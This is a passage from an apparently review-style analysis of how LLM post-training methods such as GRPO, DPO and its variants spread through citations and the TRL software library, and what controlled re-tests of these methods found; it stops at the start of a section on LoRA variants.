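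Researchers could test this by comparing the premium for papers submitted before and after February 2024. If the anonymity period was holding \*ACL papers back, the gap should have narrowed. It would be best to leave out NAACL 2024, because the rule changed while its papers were under review. NAACL's *Anonymity policy changes* explains that the old policy still covered papers from the December 2023 review cycle until 15 February.

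### Papers with company funding or company authors

Companies could also affect how far a claim spreads, through their money, staff or name. Abdalla and colleagues looked for large technology companies in the author affiliations of 78,187 papers from the ACL Anthology. The share of papers with at least one author from such a company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. At EMNLP, it reached about a quarter between 2019 and 2021.

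The median paper with a Meta author had 8.0 citations per year since publication. The figure was 4.5 for Alphabet (Google's parent company), 2.8 for Microsoft and 3.2 for Stanford. Some companies do better than leading universities on this measure and others do worse.

These figures are several years old and cover only the 100 largest technology companies on a stock exchange list. They omit OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the same method would miss DeepSeek. They also don't cleanly separate company research from academic research in NLP. Among academic staff with papers at ACL 2022 whose records the team could find, 66% had received industry funding.

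*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined funding directly in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, including ACL, EMNLP, ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS. It took funders' names from Scopus, a publication database that extracts them mainly from acknowledgements. It counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, a broader category than the "Big Tech" in its title.

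| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with other funding. This comparison isn't adjusted for conference, topic or year. Companies may also choose to fund researchers who are already successful, and some of their papers introduce software that thousands of people use, such as PyTorch. It's also unclear how old the papers are. According to the abstract, the sample covers 1998–2022, but according to the table of citations, the same number of papers came from the last five years.

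Some of the other results are weaker than they sound:

- Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so the bar is 570 citations for the industry group and 893 for the other. The medians are a fairer comparison.
- They write that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. The correlation is 0.133, which corresponds to only about 1.8%.
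- The title says that industry-funded papers are more insular. They do cite one another about two percentage points more than average, but both other groups favour their own kind more strongly.
- Industry-funded papers cite more recent work, but only slightly. The average age of their references was 4.79 years, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and just over five for papers with none recorded.

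The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest companies were moving away from conferences and releasing reports themselves. Their data can't confirm this, because the sample contains only conference papers and company employees have little reason to acknowledge their own employer as a funder. The citation advantage in the table may not apply to company reports like the one that introduced GRPO.

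### How GRPO spread

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO in February 2024, in a paper mainly about a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. PPO normally trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO removes the need for this by using each group's average reward as the benchmark:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

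If two of four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other two earn 0, the rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes the correct answers more likely. DeepSeek used 64 answers for each of about 144,000 questions.

GRPO was the last of several steps, and the paper gives test scores at three points. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

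| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training on mathematics | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

GRPO raised the model's MATH score by 4.9 points, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Supervised fine-tuning added 10.6 points, but that figure is approximate because the pre-trained model was tested with worked examples in its prompt. The gain from GRPO is good evidence that it improved this model, but it doesn't show whether PPO would have improved it just as much.

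DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes its development. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, without supervised fine-tuning. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the right format, replacing the reward model that DeepSeekMath had used. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but often wrote unreadable text. DeepSeek then built R1 with a four-stage process that started with fine-tuning on examples.

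Other researchers reacted quickly. By May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had surveyed many attempts to replicate R1 and several modified versions of GRPO. Another variant, *SEED-GRPO* (2025), came out that month, and variants such as *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) were still appearing in November 2026.

This timing suggests that R1 made GRPO popular, since DeepSeekMath had already been public for eleven months when R1 came out. A monthly count of papers that use GRPO would be a better test. Peer review came too late to start the spread, because *Nature* published a refereed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, months after other teams had begun to modify the method.

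R1's success was also weak evidence for GRPO in particular. DeepSeek had changed the base model, the rewards and the training data as well as using GRPO, and some teams that tried to replicate R1 used PPO instead.

### Crediting citations to one method

Besides presenting GRPO, DeepSeekMath describes how DeepSeek collected 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text from the web. It also gives evidence that training on code helps a model with mathematics, and reports that training on arXiv papers brought no notable improvement. Another author could cite the paper for any of these, or because they used the model as a baseline.

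*From ChatGPT to DeepSeek AI* (2025) credits Shao and colleagues with introducing GRPO, so that citation is easy to classify. *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) discusses both GRPO and the training data Shao and colleagues used, but confuses their effects. It treats DeepSeek's model outperforming larger ones, including the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath, as validation of GRPO. But Shao and colleagues report that WizardMath 70B scored 22.7% on MATH, and that DeepSeek's model had already reached 46.8% before GRPO training.

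Suppose DeepSeekMath has 1,000 citations: 600 only about GRPO, 250 only about the data or the model, and 150 about both. GRPO's citation count is between 600 and 750, depending on how a researcher treats the mixed citations. Using all 1,000 would overstate it by at least a third.

Counting only citations to DeepSeekMath would also miss people who learned of GRPO from R1 and cite only that report. Adding all of R1's citations would overcount, because many authors cite R1 as an example of a reasoning model or for its test scores.

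Citations to R1 are also hard to collect because its title changed between the preprint and the refereed version. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites the preprint under its original title, "Incentivizing reasoning capability in LLMs via reinforcement learning". *Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses the refereed version's title, in which R1 "incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning". Software that requires exact title matches would treat these as two works.

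A sounder count would start with every paper that cites DeepSeekMath or either version of R1 and remove duplicates. Researchers would then read the citing sentences to find the papers that discuss GRPO, and sort those by whether they use it, compare it with other methods or only mention it. They would also need to search for "GRPO" in papers that cite neither report, since authors often stop citing a method's source once the method is very familiar.

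### Company reports as evidence

The main argument for taking company reports seriously is that they cover experiments few others can afford. Among main-track NLP papers that reported their hardware, the median was four GPUs, which is too few to test a technique on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. If a method works on small models but fails on large ones, companies will often be the first to know.

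Companies also have a practical reason to choose methods that work, since they have to use the resulting models. When they release a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, outsiders can at least check its final performance. Peer review might not add much checking, because reviewers don't usually rerun experiments.

The argument against these reports is that they often omit what readers need to judge a particular technique. They often lack an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see how much it contributed. Without one, a report can show that a whole training process works but not that GRPO is the reason. Companies also often withhold their training data, so no one else can repeat the experiment exactly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size or training method.

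Leaving out failed runs can make an ordinary method look good. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good methods, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 1.9 points above their true average by luck alone. A reader who sees only that result can't tell luck from a real improvement. Academic authors can do the same, but a company with more computing power can try more methods.

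DeepSeek's reports are better than this in several respects. Shao and colleagues give the main settings for GRPO, and they tested their data and the effect of code training in separate experiments, though on a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. The R1 report describes two failed approaches and explains why DeepSeek abandoned them. One was rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which DeepSeekMath had presented as a possible way to use GRPO. However, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* points out that the R1 report doesn't say whether these attempts came before or after R1-Zero.

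A company report seems to be strong evidence that a technique can work within a particular training process at a particular scale, especially if outsiders can test the model. It is much weaker evidence that the technique works better than the alternatives. R1 showed that GRPO could help produce a very capable reasoning model, but the claim that GRPO is better than PPO needs support from a study that holds the rest of the training process constant.

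## When a method counts as adopted or abandoned

Adoption means using or extending a method. After R1 came out, some teams adopted GRPO by training models with it or modifying it. Many more only cited it, which does not count as adoption.

Baselines are harder to classify. Researchers who propose a rival to DPO usually train a model with DPO for comparison, mainly to show that their own method is better. If these runs count as adoption, DPO will look most popular when people are trying hardest to replace it, so it makes more sense to count baseline runs separately.

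### Four kinds of abandonment

A method counts as abandoned when its use falls and stays low, whatever the cause. People may stop using a method because it did poorly in tests, because something else does the same job, or because its useful parts now go by another name. A method that nobody adopted can look much the same in a citation database, but it doesn't count as abandoned because its use never fell.

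| What happened | Possible example | Citation pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted: tests contradicted its claims and people stopped using it | Rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which DeepSeek tried and gave up while developing R1 | Papers report failed tests, and use then falls |
| Replaced: people switched to another method for the same job | PPO, which many teams gave up for DPO and later for GRPO | Use falls while similar papers start using the newer method; background and baseline citations continue |
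| Absorbed: people use its ideas under another method's name | Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), now an option in software for DPO | Few papers name it as their method, and many that use its ideas cite only DPO |
| Never taken up | Offset DPO, a variant from 2024 | Citations come from lists of variants and comparison tables, with little use outside the inventors' own work |

These examples are tentative. DeepSeek failed to get step-by-step rewards to work, but another team might succeed. Hardly anyone seems to use Offset DPO, but confirming that would require reading the papers that cite it.

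A method can also fit more than one row. PPO clips its updates to stop a single training step from changing the model too much, and GRPO kept the clipping. Teams that replaced PPO with GRPO therefore still use part of PPO. PPO could seem to be declining in a citation count even though clipping, one of its main ideas, is as widely used as ever.

It takes time to tell that a method has failed to catch on. DPO's preprint appeared in May 2023, but people didn't find data and settings that worked until about autumn, so in August DPO would have fitted the last row of the table.

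### Separating use from mention

Studies of foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that people adapt to many tasks, offer a way to measure adoption on a large scale. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, linked 1,629 such models to 522,248 papers that cite them. They extracted the text around 1,432,152 citations, three sentences for each, and used a language model to sort the citations into three classes:

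- Background, where the authors discuss the model or compare it with others.
- Usage, where they apply the model without changing its weights.
- Customization, where they change the weights, for example by fine-tuning.

A paper counts as adopting a model if it uses or customizes it. Counting every citing paper as an adopter would have overstated adoption by 160% over the most recent five years.

Without a correction, the classifier's errors would have overstated adoption by 22% and customization by 124%. The error was larger for customization because it is the rarer class. For the same reason, a study of DPO would probably overcount papers that extend the method.

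After correction, the share of all scientific publications that used an unmodified foundation model rose from 0.05% in 2016 to 1.1% in 2024, and the share that customized one rose from 0.004% to 0.3%. In most fields, researchers used models at least three years old. These figures cover whole fields of science, so they don't show when researchers adopted or abandoned a particular model.

### Tracing the rise and decline of a model

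In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović followed 62 individual language models through 108,514 papers that cite them, this time with only two classes, context and adoption. The classifier labelled 22,504 of those papers, or about 21%, as adopters. The 160% figure from the earlier study implies an adoption share of about 38%. The two studies cover different models and years, and they show that citations do not convert into uses at a fixed rate.

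Trišović defines two measures. Time to peak is how long after release a model's use is highest. Lifespan is how long its use stays at or above half of that peak. In an invented example, papers use a method released in 2023 as follows:

| Year | Papers that use the method |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 600 |
| 2025 | 1,000 |
| 2026 | 700 |
| 2027 | 300 |

The time to peak is two years. With straight lines drawn between the yearly figures, use rises past 500 about four fifths of the way from 2023 to 2024 and drops below it halfway from 2026 to 2027, so the lifespan is about 2.7 years. A method that peaked at ten papers a year could have a longer lifespan, because each method is compared only with its own peak.

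Trišović fitted a quadratic curve to each model's yearly counts, and for 57 of the 62 models the curve rose to a peak and then fell. She also fitted a curve to all the models from each release year:

| Release year | Years from release to peak use |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 1.5 |

When she analysed the models individually, each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. Over three years, this compounds to a 61% shorter time to peak and a 54% shorter lifespan. After she controlled for release year, a model's size, architecture and openness explained little about how long people used it.

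The results for the newest models are less certain. The data end in 2025, so a model released in 2023 has at most three yearly counts. A quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three points, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the curve is the right shape. The data also cannot show a peak that comes after 2025.

Late indexing could also exaggerate the trend. Semantic Scholar adds papers with a delay, and Trišović used its records from February 2026. If many papers from late 2025 were still missing, use of every model would seem to drop in the final year, which matters most for models with few earlier years for comparison. The result weakened only modestly when she restricted the analysis to models with longer records. Language models probably do peak sooner than they used to, though the 27% could be off by a fair amount.

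### What must change for training methods

The same design doesn't transfer directly to DPO. Trišović left out methods, such as new attention mechanisms and ways of compressing models, because scientists cite them as techniques rather than adopt them as tools. Studying DPO requires new definitions for the classes and an extra class for baselines.

| Class | For a model such as Llama | For a method such as DPO |
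|---|---|---|
| Background | The authors discuss Llama | The authors discuss DPO |
| Baseline | They run Llama to compare it with their own model | They train with DPO to compare it with their own method |
| Use | They run Llama to produce their results | They train their own model with DPO |
| Extension | They fine-tune Llama | They change DPO's formula or procedure |

The same experiment can belong in one row for the model and another for the method. A team that fine-tunes Llama with standard DPO has extended Llama but only used DPO. A team that downloads Llama 3, which Meta trained partly with DPO, has used a product of DPO but not DPO itself.

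Classification errors would be a bigger problem for methods. In a hand-labelled sample, Trišović's classifier wrongly labelled about 6% of background sentences as adoption. If the errors are independent, a paper that mentions DPO in ten background sentences has a 46% chance of at least one false label (1 − 0.94¹⁰), and one is enough to count the paper as an adopter. Trišović corrected for this, but alignment papers often discuss a rival method at length, so researchers would need to re-estimate the error rates on such papers.

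The classifier also found only 57.6% of the real adoption sentences. This barely distorts the shape of a curve if the share stays constant from year to year. But authors often stop citing familiar methods, so DPO's use could seem to fall when only its citations had fallen. As with GRPO, searching the full text of papers for the name would catch many of the missing uses.

Yearly counts are too coarse for methods that spread as fast as GRPO did in early 2025, so quarterly counts would be better. Researchers should also calculate each method's share of all post-training papers. If 300 of 1,000 such papers used DPO in one year and 400 of 2,000 used it two years later, the number of papers using it would have grown by a third, but its share would have fallen from 30% to 20% because the total doubled.

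Analysts must also decide whether a paper that uses a DPO variant counts as using DPO. The safest course is to count both ways. Trišović ran a similar check by treating successive generations, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, as one model, and the results barely changed. The choice could matter much more for DPO because it has so many variants.

### How DPO spread

When DPO appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source software, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of an online course on the subject. Most openly available "aligned" models had received only supervised fine-tuning. DPO gave these groups a simpler way to train on preferences.

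Software support for DPO came before the first widely noticed successes. Hugging Face published a tutorial on fine-tuning Llama 2 with DPO on 8 August 2023, about ten weeks after the DPO preprint. The successes followed that autumn with Zephyr-Beta, from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. By the time the paper was presented at NeurIPS in December, other teams had shown that the method worked on their own models.

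Data mattered as much as the method in the adoption of DPO. UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by a language model, gave teams preference data without the cost of hiring people to compare answers. Lambert credits it with helping to start the period in which DPO dominated open post-training. Tracking citations of the DPO paper alone would miss this part of the explanation.

Many variants appeared in 2024, partly because DPO is so easy to modify. Training on one pair of answers minimizes this quantity:

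loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

margin = ln(preferred answer's probability now / at the start) − ln(rejected answer's probability now / at the start)

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. At the start, both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

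The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's falls to an eighth, the margin is again 1.39. Lambert shows a similar effect in a real training run on Olmo 1B, a small model. Such weaknesses gave researchers reasons to adjust the formula, often by changing a single line.

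| Variant | Main difference from DPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed margin, so training doesn't keep pushing the answers further apart |
| Offset DPO | Demands a larger margin when the preference is stronger |
| R-DPO | Adds a penalty to discourage longer answers |
| ORPO | Drops the starting model as a reference and combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning |
| SimPO | Drops the reference and averages over the length of each answer |
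| Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) | Needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, with no pairs |

Controlled re-tests are needed to determine whether these changes improve on DPO. Lambert, first author of the Tülu 3 report, thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. If he is right, a variant could do well in its own paper and still give other teams little reason to switch.

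Developers continued to use DPO after attention moved to GRPO. They applied it after supervised fine-tuning in SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, both from 2025. In LFM2, Liquid AI used a version that adjusts for answer length, followed by a final stage of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA combined DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization in Nemotron 3 in December 2025.

Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to do something better. On that account, frontier developers use DPO less than they did, but it remains in use in simpler training pipelines. A fall in its share of papers would be consistent with partial replacement, but the 2025 models show that developers had not abandoned it.

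### Four methods and their routes to publication

DPO and three later methods reached readers through different venues. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is a reinforcement learning method much like GRPO. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Preprint | Peer-reviewed version | Status in Hugging Face's TRL library, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
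| DPO | May 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | Stable |
| RLOO | February 2024 | ACL 2024, main track | Stable |
| ORPO | March 2024 | EMNLP 2024, main track | Experimental |
| R-DPO | March 2024 | Findings of ACL 2024 | No trainer of its own |

The table has only one method per route, so it can't show that a Findings paper has little chance of getting into widely used software. R-DPO is also a small addition to DPO's formula, which gives developers less reason to write separate software for it. Some of DPO's inventors co-wrote R-DPO, so a lack of famous names probably didn't hold it back.

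Developers first added DPO, RLOO and ORPO to the library before the methods were presented at conferences, so the conferences can't explain why they added them. A DPO tutorial appeared four months before NeurIPS. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes* records the addition of an ORPO trainer in April 2024, seven months before EMNLP. The developers added RLOO that June, two months before ACL. They must have been working from the preprints or from contact with the inventors.

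RLOO, ORPO and R-DPO are well suited to a citation comparison because their preprints appeared within about five weeks of one another. DPO's preprint appeared nine months earlier. All the counts should come from one database on one day, with each preprint merged with its conference version. Merging ORPO's versions needs particular care because its preprint was first titled "Reference-free monolithic preference optimization with odds ratio" and EMNLP published it under a different title. Lambert cites the earlier title and gives no conference.

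Total citations include papers that only mention a method, so it is more useful to compare how many papers use each method for their own models.

### Software as a second measure

Most people who train a model never write a paper about it, so citation counts don't include their use of a method. TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) is an open-source library for post-training. It implements more than 75 methods, and by March 2026 people were downloading it about 3 million times a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). People had also used it to train over 130,000 public models, according to a post by qgallouedec, one of its developers. That is about 15 times the number of papers that \*ACL venues published in 2025.

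Downloads are a poor measure of how much people use any one method because they cover the whole library and include automatic installations by servers that rebuild a program every time someone tests it. TRL had about 30 times as many monthly downloads as veRL, a rival library for larger-scale training, yet veRL had more stars on GitHub.

The labels on published models are more informative. TRL has automatically tagged uploaded models with the name of the trainer, such as "trl-dpo", since an early release described in Hugging Face's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*. Researchers could count these tags by month and compare the counts with the number of papers that use DPO. They would have to allow for people who upload dozens of versions of the same model. The counts would also miss private work, and Hugging Face says that most deployments are private.

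Version 1 of TRL, released on 31 March 2026, also divides its trainers into stable and experimental ones. Ordinary updates should not break code built on a stable trainer, but an experimental trainer may change or disappear in any release. Hugging Face decides which trainers to promote to stable by weighing how much people use them against how much work they take to maintain, so a complicated trainer can qualify if it is heavily used, and a less popular one can qualify if it is easy to maintain.

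RLOO's stable status in TRL doesn't show that many people use it, because anyone maintaining GRPO can maintain RLOO with little extra effort. The two methods differ mainly in how they calculate advantages. If two of four answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three answers, 1/3, from the correct answer's reward of 1, for an advantage of 2/3. The rest of the two procedures is so similar that large parts of TRL's code for them match almost line for line.

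Hugging Face's *TRL* overview listed each trainer's status as of version 1, and the overview from a later release shows one change among the methods below. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) is another method that trains on preference pairs.

| Trainer | Version 1.0 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLOO, GRPO | Stable | Stable |
| KTO | Experimental | Stable |
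| PPO, ORPO, CPO, BCO | Experimental | Experimental |

### Where citations and software disagree

PPO is the clearest case of disagreement. Researchers still cite it as the standard newer methods have to beat, but TRL lists it as experimental. That label partly reflects how much machinery PPO needs, and it doesn't show that the rest of the field has dropped the method. In the comparison Hugging Face published with TRL version 1, five of the eight other libraries offered PPO, although one of them relied on TRL's code.

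Trainer names can also hide the use of PPO. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods in TRL, gives settings for running Lite PPO, a simplified form of PPO, in the GRPO trainer. A count of trainers would record such a run as GRPO. The same trainer covers Dr. GRPO and most of DAPO, two modified versions of GRPO, so software records can miss the adoption of variants that papers would cite by name.

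BCO is experimental in TRL too, but NVIDIA used it in Nemotron 3. A large company can write and maintain its own training code, so it has little need for a stable trainer in a public library. A method can matter a great deal to a few well-funded teams without having enough users to justify maintaining it in TRL.

KTO's status in TRL changed twice. In early 2024, it was an option within the DPO trainer, and it later got its own trainer. That trainer had no experimental label in version 0.15, according to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page for that version, but was listed as experimental in version 1.0. In spring 2026, with version 1.3, qgallouedec announced 12 more changes to make KTO's code more consistent with DPO's and wrote that promotion was "now in reach".

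Hugging Face promoted KTO to the main package of its *TRL* library later that year. The development version of the *KTO Trainer* page already loaded KTO from the main package when 1.10 was the latest release, and the package page for *TRL* 1.11 lists it among the main trainers. The KTO paper claims that the method matches or exceeds methods trained on preference pairs, for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The announcements of KTO's progress towards stable status mention work on its code but no new test of that claim.

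## What controlled re-tests of fine-tuning methods found

To find out whether KTO trains models as well as DPO does, someone has to train models with both methods and compare them.

Researchers can repeat a published comparison by rerunning the inventors' code on the same data, which shows whether the experiment produces the published numbers. But if the inventors trained the baseline badly, a rerun will repeat the mistake. Researchers can also try the methods on a different model or dataset to see whether the result carries over. If it doesn't, the original claim may still hold for the original model.

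A controlled re-test compares methods using the same models, data, evaluation and tuning effort. Tuning means trying out settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Equal tuning effort gives researchers the same chance of finding settings that work for each method. Those settings may differ, since a learning rate that suits one method may ruin another's results. Much of the disagreement between re-tests arises because some researchers tuned the methods and others didn't.

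### The DPO and SimPO losses

SimPO's results differ dramatically between re-tests. Its loss is easiest to understand beside DPO's, which is the formula given earlier with the margin written out:

DPO loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*) ) − ln( π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*) ) ] )

SimPO loss = −ln σ( (β / |*w*|) × ln π(*w*|*x*) − (β / |*l*|) × ln π(*l*|*x*) − γ )

- *x* is the prompt, *w* is the preferred answer (the winner) and *l* is the rejected one (the loser).
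- π(*w*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *w* after prompt *x*, and π₀(*w*|*x*) is the probability that the frozen starting model gives to it.
- |*w*| and |*l*| are the lengths of the two answers in tokens.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the answers.
- γ is the lead that SimPO demands for the preferred answer.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

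SimPO has no π₀. It uses averages per token because a long answer has a low total probability just by containing many tokens.

### Twenty versions of DPO on one mathematics test

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran the largest comparison of DPO variants described here. Li wrote software in which 51 training algorithms share the same code for loading models, handling data and scoring answers. Li took Qwen 2.5 models already trained to follow instructions, trained them further on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, with preference pairs made from the models' own answers, and tested them on the other 1,319 problems.

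For the main test of variants, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using 20 versions of DPO, including the original, and ran each version five times with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training data. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
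| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60% | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven variants had a higher average than DPO and eight had a lower one. None was significantly better by Li's standard, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that changes to the loss function are worth about one percentage point.

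A separate comparison covered fewer methods and four model sizes, and here SimPO went from worst to best.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
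| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

### A four-point gain that was not significant

ORPO averaged 4.12 points higher than DPO, yet it is counted among the variants that failed to beat it. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often accept anything below 0.05, but across 19 comparisons that would produce about one false alarm on average even if every variant were identical to DPO. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, for a threshold of 0.0026.

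The p-value for ORPO depends on how much the runs varied:

standard error = √(0.60² / 5 + 2.27² / 5) ≈ 1.05

*t* = 4.12 / 1.05 ≈ 3.9

With so few runs, a *t* of 3.9 gives a p-value of about 0.013. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. To pass the stricter threshold with the same variation between runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of more than six points.

So the test could easily miss a gain that any developer would want. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which Li equates with 0.8 standard deviations. But five runs per method give only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, even at the ordinary threshold of 0.05. If two methods both vary as much as DPO did, the true difference would have to be seven or eight points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the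 corrected threshold.

A later author might shorten "None of the variants significantly beat DPO" to "None of the variants improves on DPO", but the test supports only the first claim. IPO's later results also count against the second. When Li retrained five methods with three seeds each, IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run.

ORPO may have led the other preference methods because its loss includes a supervised fine-tuning term, so it partly trains the model to imitate good answers. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% at this model size, higher than any of the preference methods. If this explanation is right, ORPO's way of comparing preferred and rejected answers contributed little to its lead.

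### One learning rate and a faulty seed

Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method in the comparison across model sizes and did not tune the DPO variants individually. Li argues that published default settings reflect what practitioners do and that tuning 20 variants would take too many runs. The first point is fair if the question is how a method performs for someone who downloads and runs it, but it doesn't help much in judging whether DPO is as good as its variants when each is optimally tuned.

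The second point is weaker than it sounds because the runs were cheap. All 100 together took about 30 hours on one GPU. Trying six learning rates and four values of β for each of the 20 versions, with one seed, would take 480 runs and cost about $430 at the same speed and Li's price of $3 an hour.

Other researchers have found that these settings matter a lot. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) tested a dense grid of settings on several model sizes in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* and concluded that DPO needs tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation goal. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) describes most methods that train on fixed preference data as highly sensitive to learning rate and batch size. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) calls tuning unavoidable and often costly.

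Li's settings, a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, probably hurt SimPO most. DPO also had a β of 0.1, but it multiplies β by a difference summed over the whole answer, while SimPO multiplies β by an average difference per token, which is far smaller. In SimPO, the result reaches 0.5 only when that average difference is 5 (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). The preferred answer's tokens would then have to be, on a geometric average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's (*e*⁵ ≈ 148).

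Few sensible pairs of answers will differ that much, so SimPO would keep adjusting the model almost as strongly for pairs the model already ranked correctly as for those it got wrong. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also argues that SimPO's β and γ are difficult to set, although this criticism helps its case for the replacement it proposes.

The random seeds were also faulty. Li's software did not pass them to the PyTorch component that orders the training data, which always used its default seed of 0, so most runs that should have differed were identical. In the original comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds. Li found and disclosed the bug, then retrained supervised fine-tuning, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at that size with working seeds. The ranking of the five methods didn't change, but DPO's average dropped by two points and SimPO's by nearly five.

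Li did not include ORPO in these reruns, and it's unclear how the bug affected the main test of 20 versions. Twelve of them ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, yet every version's test scores varied across seeds. Identical training should have produced identical scores, since the models always chose the likeliest next token. Li doesn't explain the variation.

ORPO missed the threshold mainly because DPO's scores varied so much in the main test, with a standard deviation of 2.27. In the reruns, DPO's three scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.7. If they had varied that little in the main test, ORPO's four-point lead would have passed the threshold comfortably.

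All of the training was also on a single task, GSM8K. When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the five is mostly noise, although Li interprets it as a change in the ranking. The MATH results do show that training on GSM8K didn't give any method a noticeable advantage on harder problems.

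### LoRA variants and their learning rates

Two large re-tests of LoRA show how much using a single learning rate can distort a comparison. Both used supervised fine-tuning and similar tasks, with no preference data, so they did not test LoRA combined with DPO or GRPO.

Papers introducing LoRA variants have claimed large gains. PiSSA, which sets the starting values of LoRA's small matrices from the main components of the model's existing weights, reported about 10% better accuracy on GSM8K. DoRA, which separates the size of a weight change from its direction, reported a 37.2% gain on commonsense reasoning.

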